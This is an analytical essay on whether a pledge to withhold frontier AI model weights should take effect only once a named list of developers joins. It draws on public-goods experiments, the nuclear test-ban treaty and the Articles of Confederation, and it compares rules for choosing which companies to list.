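Experiments can test whether people join an agreement when they gain nothing by refusing. In the usual design, each player in a small group gets some money to keep or put into a common fund that pays everyone. Players can first form a coalition whose members must contribute, and a participation rule sets how many must join for the coalition to take effect.

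*Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) offers the cleanest comparison, because the researchers assigned the rules. They put 196 people, mostly students, into groups of four for ten rounds. Each player had 20 points a round, and every point contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 points. Some groups needed all four players to join, some needed any three, and some tried for four and then fell back to three.

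| Rule | Rounds in which a coalition formed | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | 13.6 |
| Any three | 44% | 9.3 |
| All four, then any three | 53% | 12.4 |

The differences in how often coalitions formed under the all-four and any-three rules were small enough to be chance, even though a single refusal defeats the all-four rule. Individual players were more willing to join when nobody could stay out while the others went ahead, and this offset the extra difficulty of getting everyone in. Contributions were clearly higher under the all-four rule.

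Still, the all-four rule failed in 43 percent of rounds. Some players refused to join even though joining carried no risk and each player would have earned 32 points if all four had joined, against 20 if nobody contributed. The decisive-party argument predicts that players who want only money will never refuse, so it describes a tendency at best.

McEvoy and colleagues had groups of six players vote on how many members a coalition needed. The players then decided one at a time whether to join, each seeing the running count. A contribution cost 10 and, in the version with equal payoffs, was worth 4.5 to every player. When all six contributions were useful, groups chose to require all six members in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six joined in 82 of those 86 (95.4 percent).

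In other sessions, contributions beyond the third added nothing, so the most efficient arrangement was for three players to contribute and three to free-ride. Groups adopted a three-member rule in 59 rounds, but the coalition formed in only 28 of them, or 47.5 percent. Nearly all the failures happened because a player whose acceptance was essential refused. With equal payoffs, a player who refused gave up 3.5 points to stop three others from collecting 13.5 points each without contributing. In 18 cases, the player who refused had voted for the three-member rule minutes earlier.

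The gap between 95.4 and 47.5 percent exaggerates the effect of the rule. The figures come from sessions with different payoffs, and groups that voted for the all-six rule had already shown that they favoured it. The experiment also had only 72 participants. But an earlier paper, *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), points the same way. Players in groups of four could volunteer to join an organisation that would punish members who did not contribute, and it was set up only if every volunteer agreed. About three quarters of the organisations that formed included all four players. Volunteers often rejected smaller ones that would have left them better off, apparently because somebody else would have free-ridden.

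People resent contributing when others do not, and a list that names every frontier developer leaves no one outside to resent. The theory of self-interest does not account for this advantage. A company's board may feel such resentment less than an individual does, but its shareholders could well ask why a rival is exempt.

A number threshold also gives players a reason to refuse early. If any four of six developers are enough, the first two to announce that they will never join leave the obligations to the other four. McEvoy tested this in *Not It* with groups of ten who decided in real time. When three members were enough, coalitions formed in 96.2 percent of rounds, and most of the early decisions were to join. When six were needed, coalitions formed in 61.5 percent, and at least half of the players in each of the first four positions opted out. But contributing also cost more when the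 threshold was higher, which gave outsiders a larger advantage, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the cost.

Larger groups form institutions much less often. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation*, repeated the volunteer design with groups of four, eight and twelve, and kept the financial incentive to form an institution the same. Institutions formed in 41 percent of rounds in groups of four, 15 percent in groups of eight and 11 percent in groups of twelve. About a fifth of the players always voted against an institution that left a few people outside, and a bigger group was more likely to contain at least one such player. Everyone volunteered in 37 percent of cases in groups of four, but in only 2 percent in groups of twelve.

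Unanimity in that experiment meant agreement among whoever had volunteered, so the result does not show how a fixed list would perform. It still counts against the theorists' optimism about group size and suggests that a list of six developers is more likely to succeed than a list of twelve. In all of these experiments, members were assumed to keep their promise, and none of the experiments used a benefit that a single outsider could destroy.

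### What developers gain from one another's restraint

The argument for a list works only if each developer prefers restraint by all to restraint by none. There is good evidence that many people in the industry, including the staff who signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, feel this way about the pace of AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing more capable models "is in everyone's interest".

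There is less evidence about weights. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give up the lead to China, where open-weight models are closing the gap and spreading advanced capabilities beyond anyone's control. American labs would therefore presumably value restraint by Chinese developers, but this does not show that Chinese developers would value restraint by American labs. Companies that campaign for open weights may even welcome their rivals' releases, because they build on them. Such a developer does not prefer restraint by all, so a pledge that cannot take effect until that developer joins will never start.

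A list can fail to stop free-riding if enough developers already keep their best models closed. Suppose that three of the six in the additive example would withhold their weights anyway, for commercial reasons, and lose nothing by it. The other three already receive 1.8 each from this. If one of them refuses to join, the pledge fails but the closed models stay closed, so it gets 1.8 by refusing and only 1.6 by accepting. If only two developers would withhold their weights anyway, refusing would be worth 1.2 and accepting would be better.

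The figures are invented, but real companies face the same difficulty. A company cannot bargain with its restraint if everyone expects it to continue regardless, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are roughly in that position with their strongest models. They could gain leverage only by credibly threatening to publish them, which would defeat the purpose. The problem disappears if a single release is enough to cause the harm, because an open developer then gains nothing from three models staying closed unless the rest do too.

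### Free-riding that a list cannot reach

A list makes a developer decisive only until the pledge takes effect. After that, a developer that quit while the other five continued would go from 1.6 to 3.0 in the additive example. The test-ban treaty has the same weakness. Drafters could add a clause that ends everyone's obligations if a listed company leaves. They could also penalize departure. Barrett points out that companies, unlike states, can write their cooperation into a contract that courts will enforce, if the cooperation is legal.

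Developers who are not on the list can free-ride from the beginning. In the example, a seventh developer would receive 3.6 once the pledge is in force. If it joined, it would receive 4.2 but give up 2, for a net gain of only 2.2, so it stays out. When harms are additive, the six can tolerate this because each still gains 1.6. But when a single release is enough to cause the full harm, a release by the seventh leaves each of the six with a loss of 2. The list was supposed to protect them from this loss, but it only protects against refusal by listed companies.

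A list of names could easily miss a leading developer, because the leaders change so quickly. A list drawn up in October 2026 from the companies then in the lead might have left out Amazon, which overtook Meta weeks later. A list also can't include companies founded after it is drawn up.

Environmental treaties have dealt with outsiders in other ways. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, for instance by restricting trade. The Montreal Protocol limited trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members. India at first planned to expand its production of these chemicals and stayed out. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India joined in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and members promised to help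 pay for the phase-out.

Signatories of an AI pledge could try similar measures. Those that run cloud services might refuse to host an outsider's models, and the group might compensate a small developer for the business it lost by joining. Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. A joint refusal by large companies to deal with a smaller rival would raise the same doubts and might break competition law. It would also be less effective than the ozone restrictions. India needed foreign buyers for its chemicals, but once an outsider has published its models' weights, anyone with enough computing power can run them without a signatory's help.

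## How a list of names gives each holdout a veto

The rule that protects each listed developer also lets any one of them stop the pledge from taking effect. Political scientists call a party a veto player if a change requires its consent, and every developer on the list is one.

This veto is unusually easy to use because a developer named on the list blocks the pledge simply by not joining. One that is mildly opposed, or still waiting for its lawyers, has the same effect as one that denounces the pledge. In a body that works by consensus, by contrast, a proposal passes when nobody objects, so a reluctant member can stand aside and let it through, as van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) explain in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*.

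### Three reasons to refuse

Some parties refuse because they would be worse off under a pledge that everyone joins than with no pledge at all. If the others credibly commit to abandoning the pledge for good on 1 June, such a party will let the date pass, which reveals its reason for refusing. Only better terms, or a payment that covers its loss, will change its answer. India's objections in 1996 fit this description. So does Iran's complaint that the treaty falls short of its original disarmament aims, which appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010). A company whose business depends on publishing its best model might be in the same position.

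Other parties would gain from joining but refuse because they want something in return. If such a party faces the same final date, it accepts on 31 May without a concession. Until then, it is hard to tell from a party that would lose, because it has good reason to pose as one. Buchanan and Tullock explain in *The Calculus of Consent* that even when everyone gains from a decision, each person tries to hide what it is worth to them to get a larger share. Egypt is hard to classify because it has linked ratification to a comprehensive peace in the Middle East, which could be a bargaining demand or a real security need.

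A third group of holdouts is waiting for someone else to join first. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation judged China very likely to ratify after the United States, and noted that Pakistan had promised to sign once India did. A conditional acceptance, which binds a party only when the other is bound too, would test whether that party is only waiting, because if so it should take the offer. Pakistan offered India a bilateral arrangement not to test nuclear weapons, but South Asian Voices' *CTBT at 20* reports that India had not responded by the treaty's twentieth anniversary.

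Yet the treaty already contains a similar offer. Both states are in Annex 2, so Pakistan could have ratified in 1996 and remained free of the full ban until India also ratified. It may have declined because ratifying would have placed Pakistan, but not India, under the interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Drafters who want cautious developers to accept an AI pledge early may therefore have to postpone every obligation, including the interim ones, until every listed developer has accepted.

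### The arithmetic of unanimity

Even when each party is very likely to join, a long list may fail. If each of *n* parties joins with probability *p*, and they decide independently, all of them join with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Chance that each party joins | All of six join | All of twelve join | All of forty-four join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| 95% | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| 99% | 94% | 89% | 64% |

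If every listed party must join and each decides independently, a treaty that lists six parties has an even chance of entering into force when each is about 89 percent likely to join. With forty-four parties, each must be about 98.4 percent likely to join.

The table treats each party's probability of joining as fixed, but the rule can change it. In the experiment by Gerber and colleagues, groups succeeded in 57 percent of rounds when all four players had to join and in 44 percent when any three were enough. If the players had decided independently, each would have joined about 87 percent of the time under the stricter rule and 58 percent under the looser one. If forty-four parties all had to join, even an 87 percent chance for each would give a success rate of about 0.2 percent.

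Real parties also watch one another, so their decisions may not be independent. Suppose that each of six developers is 90 percent likely to join. If their decisions are independent, all six join about 53 percent of the time. If they always make the same choice, all six join 90 percent of the time. If no two ever refuse together, the six 10 percent risks of refusal add up to 60 percent, and all six join only 40 percent of the time.

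Developers can act together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. But a public statement is much easier to make than a binding acceptance, and the labs were discussing pace, not model weights.

States can also stall a treaty by waiting for one another. If Pakistan waits for India, India for China, and China for the United States, none of them will ratify until the US Senate acts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described roughly this chain in 2010. Russia has since joined it by withdrawing its ratification to "mirror" the American position, in the Arms Control Association's words. Suppose that American ratification has a 20 percent chance. If the other four states each had the same chance independently, all five would ratify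 about 0.03 percent of the time. If each were instead 80 percent likely to follow the state it was waiting for, and never ratified before it, the figure would be 8 percent. Even if all five ratified, Egypt, Israel, Iran and North Korea would still be missing.

### When the others would go ahead anyway

This section has so far assumed that no new pledge follows a refusal, but one could in the additive example. If F refuses, the other five could drop the condition and sign a new pledge among themselves, gaining 1.0 each instead of nothing. F foresees this, so it refuses and gets 3.0 instead of 1.6.

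E can reason in the same way. If E also refuses, the remaining four still gain 0.4 each by going ahead, and E gets 2.4 instead of 1.0. D cannot do the same, because a pledge of three would collapse. A list that its members are willing to drop therefore leads to the same result as the any-four rule, with four members and two outsiders.

The list deters free-riding only if the others can commit to abandoning the agreement when one party holds out. In Van Elteren and Kleshnina's model, such a commitment is fragile. Two members take turns making proposals, and if either breaks the bargain, they are supposed to pass only empty agreements from then on. But a proposer who can suggest anything does better with a modest proposal that the other will accept, so the punishment never happens. The threat remains credible if the rules allow only the original demand or the empty agreement, or if changing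 the proposal lowers the proposer's payoff enough.

Caring about the future can weaken the threat further. In another version of the model, a member who gives way during a dispute has a chance of restoring good relations. With the numbers van Elteren and Kleshnina chose, the punishment was credible only when the probability of another round was between about 22 and 34 percent. Above that range, members had too much to gain from reconciling.

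No clause can stop five companies from signing a new contract without the sixth, but a bond could make doing so expensive. Each of the six would deposit money with a neutral body and lose it if it joined any similar pledge without all the others. Going ahead is worth 1.0 to each developer, so a bond slightly above 1.0 would be enough. However, the five could still agree to ask for their bonds back. The companies would also have to explain to the public why they had promised to pay a penalty for withholding dangerous weights.

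If a single release is enough to cause the full harm, the five would gain nothing by going ahead without F, so the commitment needs no bond.

The test-ban treaty suggests that a fixed text can also keep a condition in place. In thirty years, supporters have not negotiated a replacement without Article XIV. But a credible threat to walk away influences only a party that wants the agreement, and the nine holdouts still have not ratified.

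### What a holdout can charge

Suppose now that the others can pay F to join. The price depends on what they would do without it:

| | The five would go ahead | The five would walk away |
|---|---|---|
| F's payoff if it refuses | 3.0 | 0 |
| Payoff of each of the others if F refuses | 1.0 | 0 |
| Least payment F would accept | 1.4 | 0 |
| Most the five would pay in total | 3.0 | 8.0 |

If the other five would go ahead without F, F gets 3.0 by staying out and 1.6 by joining, so it needs a payment of at least 1.4 to join. The five would together pay at most 3.0, because F's acceptance raises each one's payoff from 1.0 to 1.6. If the five would walk away without F, F gains by joining even without payment, but it can still ask for one because its signature is worth 1.6 to each of them.

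In that second case, the outcome depends on bargaining skill. If the five can make the final offer, F joins without payment. If F can make it, F can take almost all of the 8.0. If the five bargain as a bloc and split the total gain of 9.6 equally with F, F ends up with 4.8, including a payment of 3.2. Committing to walk away therefore removes the free ride but raises the upper limit on the payment F can extract from 3.0 to 8.0.

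Every developer on the list can try this. If two of them each insist on ending up with 5.0, their demands exceed the total gain and the pledge fails, although all six would have been better off with it.

Bargaining may not solve such problems, because people can choose not to take part. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can enforce voluntary agreements without cost reach an efficient outcome. But Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, point out that people first decide whether to bargain at all. In their simple model, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and very small transaction costs are enough to prevent the efficient result. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, find similar failures even for goods from which a group can exclude outsiders, because some people do better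 by letting others provide the good and then negotiating for access. An outsider to a pledge on weights would not even need to negotiate, since nobody can exclude it from the benefits of a safer world.

A holdout can also demand weaker terms in exchange for signing. Van Elteren and Kleshnina find that the member least willing to let a proposal pass determines how demanding it can be, however many others want more. Suppose the pledge requires developers to withhold their weights for a set period. Five would accept twelve months, but F would accept only two. A list naming all six can then produce a pledge of at most two months. Adding a seventh developer that would accept eight months leaves the limit at two, but the pledge then needs another signature, which may not arrive.

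A weak first pledge may still be worth having if the parties can strengthen it later. At Antarctic Treaty meetings, every voting state can block a proposal. In the same authors' sample of 366 proposals at these meetings, governments adopted 80 percent of proposals to revise existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, compared with 38 percent of proposals for new arrangements. However, the revisions may have been less ambitious, and some renewed what everyone already accepted.

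### Maryland and Rhode Island

All thirteen American states had to approve their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, and any amendment to it. Maryland held up the Articles until 1781 because it had no claim to the land west of the settled states and feared the power of neighbours that did. In June 1778 Congress rejected Maryland's proposed amendment by six states to five, with New York divided (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2024).

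Rhode Island, Pennsylvania and New Jersey had no western claims either, but they signed. A New Jersey delegate said they did so from "absolute Necessity", according to Macmillan's *The Problem of Western Lands*. Maryland refused to sign unless the unsettled western country became common property, and its delegates put instructions to that effect before Congress in May 1779, according to a history in the Maryland State Archives.

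Other states considered dropping the condition. That same week Virginia offered to confederate "with any one or more States", as North Carolina's delegates told their governor (*Letter from John Penn, Thomas Burke, and William Sharpe to Richard Caswell*). A letter in the Maryland State Archives' *Journal and Correspondence of the Council of Maryland* reported that Connecticut was also ready to go ahead, provided Maryland could join later on equal terms. Maryland would have lost its veto if enough states had followed, but they never formed a smaller confederation.

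Maryland ratified after both pressure and a concession. It had asked for French naval help against raids in the Chesapeake, and the French minister replied that it should ratify. Virginia then agreed to give up its lands north of the Ohio River (Washington College's *March 1, 1781*). In its act of ratification, printed in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Maryland Signs, 1 March 1781* (2024), Maryland said that its absence had encouraged the enemy. It also said that it would have gone on fighting without a confederation, and it kept its claim to a share of the western lands. Maryland seems to have stood to gain from joining and held out for better terms. Its delay also benefited the other landless states, which had lost their leverage by ratifying earlier.

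On 3 February 1781 Congress asked the states for a five percent duty on imports to pay the war debt. If fighting kept any legislature from meeting, the duty could start as soon as the others had agreed. But once Maryland's signature completed the Articles of Confederation on 1 March, the duty counted as an amendment, which needed the approval of all thirteen legislatures. Rhode Island refused, although the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (2024) records that every other state had ratified by the autumn of 1782.

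Rhode Island expected to lose from the duty, and some Rhode Islanders feared that it would make Congress independent of the states. Others did not want to pay the full value of the debt to speculators who had bought it cheaply, as the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023) explains. The legislature refused to ratify it in November 1782, and Virginia withdrew its ratification in December.

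Congress tried again in April 1783 with softer terms. The duty would last no more than twenty-five years, and the states would appoint the collectors. Under the text reproduced in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), nothing would take effect until every state had agreed. After that, no state could withdraw without the consent of all the others or of a majority in Congress. Rhode Island approved this version in March 1786, once its merchants saw the value of letting Congress regulate trade. By then New York was blocking it, and the second duty failed as well.

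Satisfying one holdout therefore did not produce unanimity, because another took its place. The veto did not protect the Confederation for long, either. *Impost Begat Convention* (2017) suggests that without the unanimity rule, or the anger it caused, the framers might have repaired Congress's finances while preserving state sovereignty. Instead they wrote a new Constitution that could take effect with nine states. Virginia and Connecticut had already proposed going ahead without every state in 1779. Rhode Island stayed outside for more than a year before it ratified in May 1790.

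### What can be said for the veto

A veto protects a party from carrying the burden alone, and for AI developers that burden may be large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that race for a prize while adding to a common risk. When one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe a stop that binds only the first mover as a trap. They propose that stops on training and release take effect only when a set number of laboratories have signed. That would give much of the same protection as a veto without letting any particular company block the start.

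A veto can also stop a bad agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* contains an argument that an open developer might use. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, one lab's research would advance every lab's frontier. No lab could gain a private lead by racing, so all would slow to the coordinated pace. This result depends on complete and immediate openness, which is far from today's practice. It also concerns the speed of research more than the misuse of published weights. Still, a developer that believes the argument has a reason other than greed to refuse.

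Defenders of a strict list add that it exposes whoever is blocking. Rhode Island's lone refusal made it the scapegoat of the Confederation, and Thomas Paine attacked it in his *Six Letters to Rhode Island*, published in the Providence Gazette between December 1782 and February 1783. Rhode Island did not yield that winter, and once Virginia withdrew its approval, it was no longer the only state blocking. The test-ban treaty has nine holdouts, each of which can point to the other eight. Exposure probably works best on the last holdout, and it does not require a list. When Microsoft and Amazon left a White House safety accord unsigned in September 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) named both within two days.

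The best defence of a list of names is that an agreement can change behaviour before it enters into force. China carried out one or two nuclear tests a year during the test-ban negotiations, and France broke its moratorium to carry out six final tests in 1995 and 1996. Both signed the treaty in September 1996, and Johnson (2013) noted in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* that neither had tested since. Maryland likewise fought alongside the other American states for years before it ratified the Articles of Confederation.

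A pledge on weights could have a similar effect, but only if developers took the interim period seriously. As the French and Chinese tests suggest, a developer that expects a restriction may hurry to publish its weights before the restriction starts. An interim promise not to do so would help, but it would again put developers that accept early at a disadvantage, which the list was supposed to prevent.

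### Being named without consent

A party on a list has not agreed to be there. As Barrett (2000) points out, no state has to join a treaty, so a listed party may still refuse, but its refusal now keeps the treaty from entering into force for the others. India reacted to being named by trying to block the whole text.

The effect of being named probably depends on why a party is reluctant. A party that would lose from the agreement would also be blamed if it failed, and may start campaigning against it. A party that wants something in return for joining may welcome being listed, because the list makes its signature more valuable. The United States kept Iraq off Annex 2 of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for that reason. A party that is waiting for a rival to join benefits if the rival is listed too.

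Public pressure can also harden a refusal. While Congress was sending a deputation to Rhode Island, Paine wrote that people resist giving up fixed opinions and "feel something like disgrace to being convinced" (Paine, in *To Robert Morris*). He suggested letting the state pass the duty for two years, with a conference of all the states after the first year, so that it could agree without admitting defeat. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive had publicly rejected coordination. A company in that position would need a similar way to reverse its position.

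Drafters could ask each developer privately before putting its name on the list. If a developer declines, the others learn of its reluctance before the agreement depends on its signature, and they can still choose a different condition for entry into force. But a developer that is bargaining can also refuse at this stage and ask what the others will offer in return for listing its name.

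## Which developers to name, and what changes when parties are companies

Drafters have to decide which developers to approach before they can sound them out in private. They could use a rule that draws the list of names from somebody else's published figures on a fixed date, as the test-ban treaty did with the reactor tables. Several kinds of figures would work, but they produce very different lists.

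### What a listing rule could measure

Laws on frontier AI mostly start from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. It places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", which must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, combined 10²⁶ operations with more than $100 million of spending on compute. Later amendments replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue threshold.

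China has drafted criteria that are closer to a ready-made listing rule. In October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post from an account linked to the state broadcaster, the markers for large models include more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability in the world's top ten.

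A developer knows its own training compute before it releases a model, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. A common method is to multiply the number of training tokens (fragments of text) by the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and then by six. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters per token, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). If each trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba's earlier Qwen3 did, the totals would be about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for Alibaba's model and 0.9 × 10²⁵ for Meta's. Alibaba's model would then be above the European threshold and Meta's just below it, and both would be far below the Californian threshold. Training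 on more data, or heavy use of reinforcement learning afterwards, could raise either total a lot.

Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but size is a poor guide to ability. A threshold of 2 trillion parameters would include Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion. It would exclude Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion, and Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), even though Ergo is the best American open model.

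Revenue is a poor criterion for this pledge. A company earns nothing directly when somebody downloads its weights, so a start-up could publish the world's best open model and still fall below the $500 million threshold. Amazon, Alibaba and Meta would all exceed it because of their revenue from shopping and advertising.

Measured capability comes closest to what the pledge is about, but the date can decide who is on the list. Suppose the rule names every developer whose best open model is no more than 180 days behind the closed frontier. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December. An existing model's lag grows by a day every day, so Amazon would be on any list dated from 1 to 6 December. It would not be on a list dated 30 November, or on one dated 7 December unless it had released a better model by then. Measuring each model's lag only once, on the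 day of its release, would keep developers from dropping off the list just because time had passed.

The choice of test matters as well. Amazon (2026), in its announcement of Ergo, compared eight open models with five closed ones. One way to use such figures is to list every developer whose open model at least equals GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model of the previous generation:

- On DeepSWE, a coding test, three developers pass: Moonshot AI, Amazon and Z.AI.
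- On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mistral passes too.
- On AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work, Meta and the maker of a model called Beam join those four.

Companies also publish different scores for the same model. Alibaba's charts gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 59.6 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*), while Amazon cites an independent leaderboard that gives it 65.2. A listing rule therefore needs a named test, a fixed version of it and someone neutral to run it.

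### Three rules compared

Drafters could instead choose companies by what they have done. A release-record rule would name every developer that has published the weights of a language model since August 2025. A membership rule would name companies that already belong to some group, much as the test-ban treaty relied on seats in the Conference on Disarmament. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, identifies one such group, the twelve companies that had published a policy on severe risks from their models by December 2025.

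The table applies both rules to the main candidates, along with a capability rule that requires an open model to match GPT-5.5's score of 69.2 on DeepSWE.

| Developer | Release record | Matches GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE | Published safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes (77.9) | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes (74.2) | Yes |
| Z.AI | Yes | Yes (69.5) | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No (59.1) | No |
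| Meta | Yes | No (56.6) | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | No (3.7) | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax | Yes | Not in Amazon's comparison | No |
| OpenAI, Google | Yes, for weaker models | Not in Amazon's comparison | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | No open model | Yes |

Only Amazon satisfies all three, and in November it would have satisfied only one. The release-record rule is too broad because it includes Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3 Ultra is far from the frontier on this test, and OpenAI and Google, which publish only weaker models. The safety-policy rule leaves out every Chinese developer, including the one with the best open model. It also includes companies such as Naver, G42 and Cohere, whose absence would hardly affect a pledge on frontier weights.

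The capability rule gives the shortest list, but the margins are small. Z.AI qualifies by 0.3 points, and the maker of Inkling 2 Small misses by 1.9. A more basic fault is that the rule considers only models that companies have already published. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta keeps a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed. The pledge is supposed to stop companies from publishing their strongest models, so the rule should test each company's strongest model, open or closed, and use the release record to judge which companies might publish theirs.

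### A draft list for late 2026

In Raschka's comparison, several flagship open models came out two to six months behind the closed frontier. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind that November. In September, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the usual lag at about four months.

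On some tasks the gap is much wider. In Amazon's comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 35.7 on a test of scientific work, against 70.2 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, the best open model, Ergo, scored 20.5, against 72.6 for Fable. Drafters who worry mainly about models that can work alone for long periods may therefore have more time than the overall index suggests.

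Chinese companies have published most of the leading open models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key releases from February to August 2026, all by Z.AI or Moonshot. MiniMax announced in August that it planned to publish a new model. In October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the proposed export rules and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing.

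Alibaba, by contrast, has been moving away from open weights. On 3 August it launched Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish the weights the following week. Days later, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of what large commercial users earn from its next open model. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max and kept the weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. A list based only on past releases would treat Alibaba as a committed publisher, when it may already be practising the restraint the pledge requires. But Alibaba hasn't promised to keep withholding weights, so it could still publish those of its next flagship.

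Meta is in a similar position. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, issued a manifesto for an open-source approach in August (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). In October the company published Muse Spark Open after giving it extra safety training and checking it against internal risk thresholds (Chen, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026). It cited security and performance as reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed. Meta might give up little by signing if the pledge covered only each company's strongest model, but much more if it covered every model above a fixed level of ability.

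Amazon said it released Ergo because customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Mistral is the main European candidate, and its open model, Mistral Large 4, beats GPT-5.5 on two of the three tests above.

A reasonable first draft would name eight companies: Moonshot AI, Z.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax from China, Meta and Amazon from the United States, and Mistral from France. DeepSeek and MiniMax are included because of their track records, and a neutral evaluator should test their best models before the list is final. The maker of Inkling 2 Small would be the next to consider.

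It is harder to decide whether to add OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already withhold their strongest models. If they were left out, open developers would give up their main selling point while closed competitors gave up nothing, and a closed lab would remain free to publish its models later. If each of the eight is 90 percent likely to accept, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept is 43 percent. Adding three companies that are each 98 percent likely to accept lowers this only to about 40 percent. That small reduction seems worth accepting for a pledge that the eight are more likely to consider fair.

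### When companies change

States seldom merge with their neighbours or sell their reactors, but companies change often. Ergo was Amazon's first open-weight model developed in-house, so it could not have been predicted from the company's release record. METR's group of companies with safety policies, however, had included Amazon a year earlier. A broader rule can therefore cover a future publisher, but it also gives vetoes to many companies that never publish anything important.

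Elon Musk's AI company shows how a name can go out of date. METR's 2025 document and accounts of the White House accord call it xAI, while ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) calls it SpaceXAI. Renaming a company does not change its obligations, and a registration number next to the name would settle any doubt. Other changes need more care:

- If one company merges into another, the survivor normally takes over its contracts. But before the pledge starts there may be no acceptance to take over, and the drafters have to decide whether the survivor inherits the empty place on the list.
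- If a company sells its models and keeps its corporate shell, the buyer normally does not take on the seller's promises. The pledge would have to forbid the sale of covered weights to anyone who has not accepted it.
- If a listed company dissolves before accepting, its name has to come off automatically. Otherwise the pledge can never start.

A listed company could also obey the pledge but let a subsidiary publish the weights. California's revenue test counts a company's affiliates, which the law defines by common control. The same definition would cover a subsidiary here, but not a spin-off in which the parent keeps only 30 percent of the votes. Attaching the pledge to the weights as well as to the company is therefore safer. The developer would agree not to publish the weights or give a copy to anyone free to publish them. New York's first bill also covered some models trained on the outputs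 of a frontier model, a method called distillation. Without such a clause, the pledge would let an outsider use a listed company's closed model to train an open one.

The opposite difficulty arises when a listed company falls behind. Its restraint may no longer matter much, but its signature still counts as much as any other listed company's toward bringing the agreement into force. Nvidia would be in this position under the release-record rule if its next models scored like Nemotron 3 Ultra. It might sign readily because it would have little to give up, or it might hold out for favourable terms on something else.

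### A frozen list or a revised one

The test-ban treaty's list is fixed. For companies, a fixed list has the benefit that nobody can add a condition after a developer has signed. But after a year or two, the list may give vetoes to developers whose participation no longer matters much and leave out the developer whose restraint matters most.

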